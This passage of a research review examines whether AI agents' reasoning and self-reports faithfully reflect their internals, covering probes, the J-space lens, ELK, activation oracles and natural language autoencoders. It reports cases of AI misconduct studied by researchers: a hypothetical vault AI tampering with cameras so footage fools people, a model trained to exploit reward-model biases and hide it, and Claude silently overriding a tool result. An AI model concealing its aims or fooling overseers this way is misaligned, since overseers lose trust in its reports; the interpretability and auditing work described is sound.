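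A control experiment gives better evidence that the activations held information the agent didn't use. In a different grid with four rooms, the researchers used the same activations to fit values first to the agent's moves and then to the best possible moves. The first fit predicted 45.4% of the agent's moves. The second predicted 96.0% of the best moves, so the activations contained nearly everything needed to play well. The best moves may also be easier to predict because they follow a regular rule and the agent's moves are partly random.

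### When does the model settle on a move?

A model's written reasoning might determine its move or follow a choice it has already made. Okcu and colleagues used a version of the truncation test to study this in 1,276 decisions. They stopped the reasoning at up to 80 points, forced an immediate answer, and recorded the probability of each move. They define commitment as the first point after which the model's preferred move never changes.

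The model typically committed to a move about halfway through its reasoning, after changing its preference six times on average. The researchers also found 753 decisions in which the model announced its final move and then mentioned no other. In all but one, the forced answers had settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words).

This doesn't mean that the model had decided before it began to reason. In 63% of all decisions, the text named a candidate move before the preference settled. Announcements also come late because of how they are defined. If the model writes "up is best" and then checks that left is blocked, the first sentence doesn't count, because the text goes on to mention another move.

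The text nevertheless had a strong effect on the forced answers, even when it didn't match the grid. The researchers gave the model the grid from one decision and the first 10%, 50% or 90% of its reasoning from another decision, which had ended in a different move. On average, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made on that grid only 13% to 17%. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its answer in only 5.8% of cases.

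A single sentence could also change the answer. The researchers added "Wait, I should double-check this", followed by the claim that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched when the probability of the move it would eventually make was below 70%, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the answer in only 9.6% of cases. But the model had to answer immediately after the false claim, without checking it against the grid, so such a sentence may change the agent's actual move less easily than it changed the answer in this test.

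Changes to activations had much less effect. The researchers edited the activations at the last 12 or so tokens of reasoning, from which a small network could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction did. Replacing all of one layer's activations at those tokens with activations from a run that favoured another move produced that other move in 20.8% of cases.

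These results are compatible because the announcement is only a small part of the text. Suppose a model writes that it is below the key with a wall on its right. If forced to answer at that point, it would already go up. It spends another 500 tokens checking the route, then writes, "So the answer is up." The early description led to the choice, and the last sentence reported it. Transplanted reasoning changes the choice because it replaces the early description. An edit to the last 12 tokens leaves that description in place, and the network can read it again when it computes the answer. The failed edits also started from activations that predicted how firmly the model had decided, which may be stored separately from what it had decided.

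An explanation that a model writes after choosing a move is suspect, though it may still be true. If the model settles on "up" and only later writes that the route on the left is too long, that thought can't have led it to "up" in the first place. But the later text could still have changed the choice, as the inserted sentences did, and a model may keep its choice partly because it checked and found no mistake. To test whether a late reason mattered, researchers could rewrite it to say the opposite, then let the model finish reasoning before it moves.

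### Does the agent use what the probe finds?

These comparisons with internal states assume that the probe has found the belief that produced the action. If the agent never uses the decoded information, a statement that contradicts it may still be faithful, because the statement may describe what the agent does use. Sobotka and colleagues warn that their comparison of probes and reports doesn't show which belief governs the action. They define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can read at the moment of choice, whether or not the model acts on it.

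Several of their results fit this rival reading. The 95% figure is for beliefs about the opponent's strategy, which a predictor could estimate almost as well from the raw record, so the probe, rather than the model, may have counted the opponent's past moves. Steering along the probe's direction had only a modest effect. The activations just before the choice also contained the answers the models would give if asked, and for the opponent's strategy and type, probes could read these answers more easily than the truth. Llama's activations may therefore have held both an accurate estimate of the opponent and the less accurate one that Llama reported. Its moves may have depended on either estimate, both or neither.

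The strongest evidence for the rival reading comes from the task with two types of opponent. In the hardest version, the prompt gave only a payoff table for each type, and the model would have had to work out from each table how that opponent would play. The probes identified the opponent's type least accurately in this version. Yet Llama chose the best action 94% of the time and Qwen 86%, more often than when the prompt described both strategies directly. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted directly on the past moves and the payoffs, without first identifying the type. If a model that worked this way said, "I think this is the second type, so I'll play B," its statement could be correct about the opponent and predict the model's move, even though its network had not identified the type before choosing.

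Other evidence counts against the strongest form of the rival reading. Steering changed the models' choices in the matrix games, so the decoded direction had some effect. In the easier version of the task, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30 of Llama, shortly before the model's own action became easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. We would expect that order if the network used the type to choose the action, but it is only a correlation. A 2026 paper by Cheng and others, which Deb and Krishnan cite, found a looser connection between belief and action in models that decide whether to call a tool. Probes could decode both the belief that a call was needed and the decision to make one, but the directions representing them became less similar in later layers.

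Sobotka and colleagues reply that their conclusion holds even under the rival interpretation. They argue that later parts of the network could easily read the accurate information, so a model that doesn't use it has still failed to turn what it has into good play. This is a reasonable explanation of why models play badly, but it doesn't settle whether the models' statements are faithful.

The matrix games could distinguish the two readings. Suppose the decoded probability that the opponent will play A is 80%, and the model's stated probability is 60%. With the payoffs in the earlier example, A is the better choice under the decoded belief and B is better under the stated one. Researchers could collect many games in which the two beliefs favour different actions, swap the letters in half of them to cancel the preference for A, and count how often the model's choices follow each belief. If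 the choices followed the stated belief, the mismatch with the probe would be no reason to call the statement unfaithful. If they followed the decoded belief, the statement would not describe what guided the model's play. Steering each belief separately would then show whether it caused the choice or only agreed with it.

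## Can a model state the rules it acquired in training?

The agents in the experiments so far could reread at least some of what they had learned, because their notes or the record of past rounds were in the prompt. A model that learns a game from thousands of training examples has no such record. Training adjusts its weights until it plays well, without anyone writing down the rules. Unless it guesses correctly, the model can explain how the game works when asked only if what it learned for choosing moves also affects what it says.

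In a February 2026 experiment, researchers trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, on four tasks. The models had to give each answer without first writing out any reasoning. The researchers then asked the models to explain their answers and state the rules.

### Learning to play without learning to explain

The easiest task was to put four to eight whole numbers in increasing order. It served as a baseline, because a model that couldn't explain sorting probably couldn't explain anything harder. In the chess task, the model had to give the first move of the solution to a puzzle from the website Lichess.

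In the lookup task, the prompt contains one table that assigns numbers to several Greek letters and another that assigns a colour to each number. The model receives two letters and has to name a colour by subtracting the smaller number from the larger and looking up the result. If alpha is 9, beta is 4, and the second table lists 5 as green, the answer is green. The subtraction rule isn't in the prompt, so the model has to learn it from examples. Both tables change every time, so it can't memorise the answers.

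The researchers designed this task so that they could be fairly sure the network has to use the difference between the two numbers in some form. The numbers affect the colour only through their difference, so a network couldn't reliably name the right colour without it. The network could use the difference indirectly, for instance by checking which number in the second table makes 9 when added to 4. But an explanation that mentions neither subtraction nor an equivalent step must be leaving out something the network needs.

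The fourth task was an invented game called Hot Square Capture, played on a 4 × 4 board. White's only piece starts on a1, and Black's starts in the opposite corner, d4. On each turn a player moves one square horizontally or vertically, and wins by capturing the other's piece. A piece can capture only from a "hot" square, one whose column and row numbers add up to an even number. For example, a piece on b2 can capture a piece on b3, because 2 + 2 is even, but a piece on b3 can't capture one on b2.

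Both models got better at all four tasks, but their explanations of chess and Hot Square Capture didn't improve. According to one explanation, a move is valid depending on whether the square between the two pieces is hot. (The phrase "hot square" isn't evidence of learning, since it is in the game's name.) A false rule can still be faithful, but this one probably isn't, because it can't be applied to captures, which happen only between neighbouring pieces with no square between them.

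A faithful explanation is harder to specify. The researchers calculated the best moves for all 480 positions and found that 86% are draws if both sides play well. In a drawn position, a player only has to avoid a losing move, and a network might learn which moves are safe without representing "hot" squares. The researchers acknowledge that they could be wrong about the reasoning inside the models. This doubt applies less to the lookup task.

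The models could usually explain sorting, though not reliably. One answer was that the numbers were ordered by length and then alphabetically. The researchers treat this as a mistake, but for whole numbers it gives the same order as sorting by size, since shorter numbers are smaller and numbers of equal length compare digit by digit. This is another theory that predicts every output but may still misdescribe the computation. The good explanations of sorting aren't strong evidence of faithfulness either, because a model asked to justify a particular answer already has the sorted list, and increasing order is the obvious guess.

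In another version of the lookup task, the hidden step was addition instead of subtraction, and the trained model often stated the rule correctly. The researchers later realised that it had guessed the rule about as often before any training on the task, so guessing could explain its correct answers.

They also trained both models on Hot Square Capture while letting them reason in writing before each move. The researchers expected this to produce sensible explanations. Both models learned to play the game, but neither learned to state its rules or give correct reasons for its moves. Before training, both had said that they didn't know the game. Afterwards, Llama gave false rules, while gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it didn't know the rules. If training rewards only the move, stating the rules correctly earns no reward unless it helps the model choose a move, and this game seems simple enough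 to play without stating them.

These results come from two fairly small models with very narrow training. The models often did notably worse when the task changed slightly, such as when they had to insert a new number into a list that was already sorted. A network that has learned such a narrow skill may not contain a general rule to state. The training also damaged the models' ability to talk. The researchers mixed in ordinary question-and-answer examples to prevent this, but after long training on chess the models still tended to answer questions about chess with a move. They could therefore have failed to explain their chess moves because they had lost the ability to discuss chess at all.

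### Preferences that a model can report

Larger models have done better in a different kind of test. Dillon Plunkett and others introduced it in 2025, and Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, extended it to look inside the network. They trained language models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines that differ in five attributes, such as price and noise. Each character has a hidden weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute, and the value of an option x is

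U(x) = sum over the five attributes of pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) ÷ (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where pᵢ is the weight of attribute i, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range. In training, the model sees pairs of options and learns to pick the one with the higher value, but it never sees the weights. Because the weights are random, Samsa may well prefer noisy machines, so common sense is no help.

In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. They also used a series of its choices to estimate the weights it had actually applied, and correlated the two sets. Atkinson and colleagues call this correlation "faithfulness", but it measures only how well the model's statements match its choices. They use "grounding" for the further requirement that the statement ar
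ise from the process it describes, which is closer to what "faithful" has meant so far.

Models of every size in the Qwen3 family learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report correctly the weights it used in choosing. It did so much later than it learned to choose well. Early in the training of one 32B model, the weights it applied had a correlation of 0.82 with the weights it was meant to learn, but only 0.25 with the weights it stated. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report anything. The 4B and 8B models tended to state the reverse of what they chose, and nobody has explained why.

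Size may partly explain why the models in the February experiment failed, but it can't be the only factor. The Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters couldn't report its weights when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. In the 32B model, too, the learned preferences had moved five or six layers earlier by the time the reports became accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a network already has mechanisms for putting information into words, and that these can use a preference only if training stores it in an early enough layer.

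The questions in the two experiments also differed in how much information they gave the model. The question about washing machines named all five attributes, so the model only had to supply five numbers. The question about Hot Square Capture did not mention columns, rows or even numbers, so the model had to come up with them itself. That is harder, and an agent in an unfamiliar game usually has to do it too. Other work that Atkinson and colleagues cite has mixed results. Models can sometimes describe policies or classification rules that they learned only from examples. But when another team tested models on their knowledge of language, a model's reports about itself had little advantage beyond what its similarity to other models could explain.

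### Do the report and the choice share a mechanism?

A network might learn one set of weights for choosing washing machines and, separately, a fact about what Samsa likes. To test whether the network's reports and choices have a common source, Atkinson and colleagues trained *adapters*, small sets of extra weights, while keeping the rest of the network fixed.

They trained two adapters for each of 32 new characters, one on top of the early version of the 32B model, which reported badly, and one on top of the late version, which reported well. They kept only pairs in which both adapters chose well and only the one on the late version also reported well. Then they gradually scaled each adapter's contributions from zero to full strength and calculated how much each contribution changed the model's predictions, once while the model made choices and once while it reported its weights. If the same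 parts of the adapter matter for both tasks, the two sets of scores should be similar.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the adapters that reported well and 0.08 for the others, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. In the adapters that reported well, layer 38 of 64 mattered most for both reports and choices. In the others, layer 38 also mattered most for reports, but layer 49 mattered most for choices.

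Those scores are estimates, so the researchers also tested the idea by intervention. They ranked the parts of an adapter by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task they recovered. Models that reported their rules well needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share as models that reported them badly.

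This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than any match between words and choices, and obtaining it didn't require reading the reports. But in the main comparison, every good reporter was built on the late version of the model and every bad one on the early version, so other differences between the versions could contribute to the result. The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method can't establish whether a particular model's report is faithful. Atkinson and colleagues note that an adapter with accurate reports and low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", one that gives the right weights for the wrong reason.

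### A correct description of the wrong method

No textbook explains Hot Square Capture or Gregor Samsa's taste in washing machines, so a model can't take its explanation of them from one. When a skill is familiar, a model can correctly describe a method that it doesn't use. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models adds two numbers. They found that one path estimates the rough size of the sum while another, running in parallel, works out its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) summarise the finding by saying that the model's report had little to do with how it reached the result.

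The finding is consistent with an experiment by Sutter and colleagues, in which Llama-3.1-8B still added correctly after they removed its apparent "carry" variable. This kind of mismatch between stated and actual method is also harder for an auditor to detect than a false rule. Anyone who knows Hot Square Capture can see that the model has the game's rules wrong, but the schoolbook method of addition gives the right sums, so an auditor has to look inside the network to discover that the model uses a different one.

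### Which internal states can reach a model's words?

One explanation is that only some of a network's internal states are in a form the model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for those states in Anthropic's Claude models. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, identifies the words that a given set of activations would make the model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

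Each layer of a language model reads and updates a vector of activations at every token. Let h(ℓ, t) be that vector at layer ℓ and token t, and let h(final, t′) be the vector at the last layer for the same or a later token t′. The first step is to calculate

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The expression being averaged is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final vector changes when somebody slightly changes each number in the earlier one. The average covers a thousand prompts, every token t in them and every t′ from t onwards. It is there to remove effects that depend on one particular prompt. An activation that makes the model say "spider" in a single odd sentence will hardly affect the average, while one that makes "spider" more likely in many contexts will. The lens then converts an activation vector h into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

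lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

Here W is the model's own table for turning final activations into token scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 34 layers. Given the text "the animal that spins webs has", the top word in layers 22 to 24 was "spiders", which is not in the text.

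At each layer, the lens also gives one direction in the activations for every token. The *J-space* consists of all the activations that are sums of positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually 25 at most. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in a model's activations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens's words are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers, name ideas in a broad middle band, and switch to the next word of the output in the last few layers.

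That small part of the activations has a large effect on what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. When they swapped the inside part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part. Some effect on the model's words is expected, because the method picks out directions by that effect, but the model also reasons with these directions, which is more surprising. For example, the model must work out that the animal that spins webs is a spider before it can say how many legs the animal has. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed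 from 8 to 6.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) suggests why one representation can serve so many purposes. In some parts of the network, J-space patterns connect to about a hundred times as many components as ordinary patterns do. Information in J-space is available to whichever parts of the network can use it, including those that produce reports.

### What the model can do without it

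A model can also use information that isn't in the J-space. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to keep track of how many characters are in each line. It breaks the lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appear in the lens. When asked for the length of a line, it answers correctly, and numbers do appear. For one passage it answered 46. After Gurnee and colleagues replaced the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties, it answered 65. The same replacement didn't change where it broke lines when it continued the text.

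Sometimes a word is in the J-space but the task doesn't depend on it. As Claude read a passage in Spanish, researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked what language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish, so the language it stated didn't match the one it wrote in.

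The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly. At each token, they removed the ten most active directions from a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Even with the heaviest suppression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could judge the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage almost as well as before. On questions like the one about the spider, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. On analogies, translations, summaries and sonnets, it did worse than the smaller, unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep them in its activations.

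Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks a model can still do without the J-space "automatic" and the others flexible. The boundary isn't sharp. Simple factual recall is supposed to be automatic, but the model's score on trivia questions fell sharply without the J-space. The researchers say they can't predict whether a task needs the J-space, and they suggest defining "automatic" as not needing it. Under that definition, calling a skill automatic restates the experiment's result without explaining it.

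### Applying the idea to learned rules

None of these experiments studied a game that a model had learned through training, so what follows is an inference. A model trained on Hot Square Capture may choose its moves the way Claude breaks lines, through computations that never place a rule in the J-space. When asked about the rules, the model would then have nothing relevant to draw on, and would produce a plausible sentence from the game's name and its general knowledge of games. This would explain why better play didn't lead to better explanations. It might also explain why written reasoning didn't help, if the model didn't need the written text to choose its moves.

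In the line-break experiment, a question was enough to bring the line's length into the J-space, so a learned rule might also become reportable when somebody asks for it. But the model can represent a line's length as a familiar word. The rule about hot squares might be spread over many small adjustments to the weights, and the model may never represent it as a single thing.

A similar distinction, between the values a model computes and how it computes them, would help with the addition case. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. The model might therefore be able to report that it passed through 21, but the lens doesn't show how it added 4 and 17. Neel Nanda, who also worked on the Othello models, wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* at Anthropic's invitation. He expects the lens to show which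 variables a model stores but reveal little about how it computes them. A theory of a game consists largely of claims about how one variable leads to another.

The account also fits the preference experiments only loosely. Atkinson and colleagues found that reports improved when preferences moved to earlier layers, which makes sense if the network needs the information before it forms a statement. But the two peaks they found, at layers 38 and 49 of 64, are about 60% and 77% of the way through the network. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space holds meaningful words from about 38% to 92% depth. If Qwen3 has a similar band, both peaks fall inside it, and something other than being in the band must explain why some reports are better than others.

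The lens can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It also doesn't show how the concepts it lists relate to each other. If "capture", "square" and "even" appeared while a model played Hot Square Capture, the list would be the same whether the model could capture only from even squares or only onto them. *Natural language autoencoders*, which describe activations in whole sentences, could express the difference, but they take more compute and have a greater risk of confabulation.

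Nanda reproduced the main findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and found the evidence for a shared internal workspace convincing. He is less sure that the finer details will hold for other models, and he expects the lens to miss some concepts and flag others wrongly, so he would use it mainly to generate hypotheses. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports a less favourable claim by the writer Erik Hoel, that Anthropic's own code reveals no clear division into early, middle and late layers in open-weight models. Much of the other commentary is about consciousness, but the evidence about what models can report doesn't depend on that debate. Dehaene and Naccache regard the J-space as a landmark for consciousness research, while Hoel's essay for The Intrinsic Perspective, *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, calls it an unfalsifiable way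 to track consciousness.

Researchers could test the inference, because both models in the February experiment have public weights. They could train one on Hot Square Capture and apply the lens twice, once while it chooses a move and once while it answers a question about the rules. If words related to even squares appeared in neither case, the lens would give no sign that the rule was available to report. If they appeared only during the question, the researchers could change them and see whether that affected the model's play as well as its answer.

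### People who can't explain what they have learned

Psychologists have found similar gaps in people. In 1984, Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked volunteers to control simulated systems, including a sugar factory whose output depended on the size of its workforce. With practice, the volunteers got better at reaching a target but not at answering questions about how the system worked. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people didn't recognise what had influenced their choices and gave other reasons. The two argued that people often explain their own behaviour with general beliefs about what causes what, much as an outside observer would. The model that described schoolbook addition may have done something similar.

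Later researchers questioned both conclusions. Some argued that the questions about the sugar factory didn't test what the volunteers knew. A person who remembers which settings worked in particular situations can control the factory without knowing a general rule, and might do well on questions about those situations. Critics of Nisbett and Wilson, including Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, held that people can report accurately on thoughts that have their attention, especially if they speak while they work on a problem. Dehaene and Naccache similarly say that human introspection is genuine but largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking.

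The criticism about the questions applies to the February experiment too. A model that can't state the rules of Hot Square Capture might still be able to answer that a piece on b3 can't capture one on b2. Researchers could ask about many such cases in ordinary sentences, with wording not used in training, and compare the answers with the untrained model's. If the trained model did much better, it could express what it learned case by case, and an auditor could work out the rule from its answers. If it did no better, despite playing well, it could use what it learned to choose moves but not to answer questions about them.

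## Can another model translate an agent's internal states into words?

Researchers can train a second language model, called an *activation verbalizer*, to describe an agent's activations. This might work even when the agent can't put a learned rule into words or would answer dishonestly. But a verbalizer's description can be fluent and still be wrong about the agent's computation, so researchers have to check whether it is faithful.

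### Two reporters with the same score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why such a translator is hard to train. Its example is a building called the SmartVault, where an AI system guards a diamond. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then picks a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their footage would look just as good. But the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the tampering to predict that footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

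People can only supply reliable answers for plans they understand, so they have to train the reporter on simple cases and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. At least two kinds of reporter would get all the simple cases right. A *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. A *human simulator* reports what it predicts a person would believe after watching the footage. Both have the same training loss, so the data give no reason to expect one over the other. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator fits the data better, because it copies their mistakes. Their answers start to differ when people most need the reporter, on plans too complicated for people to follow.

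Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the training data. For example, a person could secretly tamper with the camera and then supply the correct answers, which would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts would also answer these cases correctly, and it would still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands. The predictor may also have no concept that closely matches "diamond". The Othello model, which tracked "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, is a mild case of this.

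Christiano and colleagues consider the worst case, so they reject a training method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would actually produce. The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for better methods, and its *ELK prize results* include a proposal to compare two worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a hacked camera hides its theft. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter's answers could also differ for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

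The same problem would arise in the key game. Suppose researchers train a reporter to answer "Does the agent expect the door to open?" for the agent that tracks the yellow tile, and people label the training levels by whether the agent holds the key. In a level where the agent has stepped on the tile but has no key, a direct translator would answer yes, because the agent expects the door to open. A human simulator would answer no, which would be correct about the door but would misreport what the agent expects.

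### Training on questions with known answers

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation vector v from the studied model to the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

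h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

The oracle learned from about a million examples whose answers were known from the text that produced the activations. Some were questions about the instructions the model had received, such as what tone to use. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. An oracle is therefore trained on easy questions, and only experiments can show how it answers harder ones.

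In one experiment, models had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The word wasn't in the prompt either. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal states. The oracle wasn't trained on activations from any model with a secret, so what it had learned carried over to a new kind of question. But it was still wrong in most cases, and it often guessed because its training didn't teach it to express uncertainty.

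*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists the main problems with these models. Oracles invent details or give answers too vague to disprove. They can also succeed by *text inversion*, which means reconstructing the text that produced the activations and answering from that. An oracle that does this resembles the human simulator, because it reports what a reader of the text would conclude.

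To discourage text inversion, Bauer and colleagues had a language model write new training questions. The model split a chain of thought in two and asked about the second part, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They also recommend asking the same question several times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers that at least eight of ten attempts agreed on, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer.

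### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which researchers rarely have for a model's internal state. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found a way to train without them. Their method produces several short paragraphs about an activation, whereas the lens for the J-space lists single words.

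A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V receives one activation vector h and writes an explanation. The reconstructor R sees only the explanation and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors:

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary prediction, with the true activation as the right answer. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, so an explanation earns more reward if the reconstructor gets closer to the activation. The researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

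FVE = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − mean activation‖²)

A reconstructor that always outputs the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 20% to 40% of the error from always outputting the mean.

When this training began from a plain copy of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because the copy had never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read pieces of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This *warm start* produced an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. But Opus had seen only the text, so the verbalizer first learned to write what a reader of the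 text would find plausible. In the SmartVault example, this corresponds to training a human simulator, with Claude in place of the human. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

The later training doesn't require faithfulness either. It rewards any text from which the reconstructor can recover the vector, even a private code between the two models. The researchers looked for such a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

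That meaning can still be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successfully reconstructing an activation from a text shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. In the same way, "the tall man in the red coat, named Smith" may pick out the right person in a room even if his name is Jones.

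*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this argument with an experiment that used reconstruction error to match each explanation to one of 40 activations. The matches were correct 95.0% of the time with the original explanations and 94.9% of the time after the researchers made one claim in each explanation false. Making one claim false increased the reconstruction's angular error by only 0.06 degrees, while substituting the explanation of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. The training signal therefore barely penalizes the verbalizer for getting an individual claim wrong.

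### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". The explanation of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, before Claude had written any of the second. Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit an explanation like this and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

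The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the explanation and changed related words to match, such as "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to Claude's activations at that point. When the added difference was large enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked in only about half the attempts, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the smaller Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder for a different layer.

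Here, the edit might have just made Claude more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids that problem. The prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered Claude with the difference between the vectors for the two versions. This increased how often Claude gave odd numbers, and by more than a random vector did. The edit didn't name any number, so it probably changed something that Claude used to choose one. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

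These edits, like edits to an agent's notes, can't show why the model made its original choice, so the researchers also checked some explanations by other methods.

In the check most relevant to agents, a user gave Claude an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to run code. The tool was rigged to return 492, but Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that Claude had computed the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active when Claude read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's output.

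Some explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph supports the explanations' account of the arithmetic, but it provides much less evidence about whether "deception" was a good description of Claude's state.

### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

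Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether explanations help with a whole investigation. The model under investigation was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. It had learned from invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases of *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

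The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to discover that the suspect knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that the suspect put chocolate in recipes. With an autoencoder, the agent could succeed without access to the training data. In a typical success, it got the suspect to add chocolate to a recipe and then found explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks activations into separate features, did not reliably help. They showed a feature for chocolate in recipes but nothing connecting it to the other biases.

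Agents that could search only the early training data, where the invented documents were, did well without the autoencoder and gained nothing from it. It also didn't help agents find significantly more of the suspect's odd behaviours. The researchers already knew which layer to read, because earlier work on the same kind of model had located a feature for reward-model bias there. Autoencoders trained on a later layer produced text about individual biases but not about reward models. Someone investigating an unknown model would have to find the right layer without such earlier work.

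### How much of an explanation is true?

Explanations from autoencoders often contain *confabulations*, fluent statements that have no basis in the model or its input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this by running the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary text. Haiku 4.5 then extracted the claims in each explanation that could be checked against the text and judged whether they were true.

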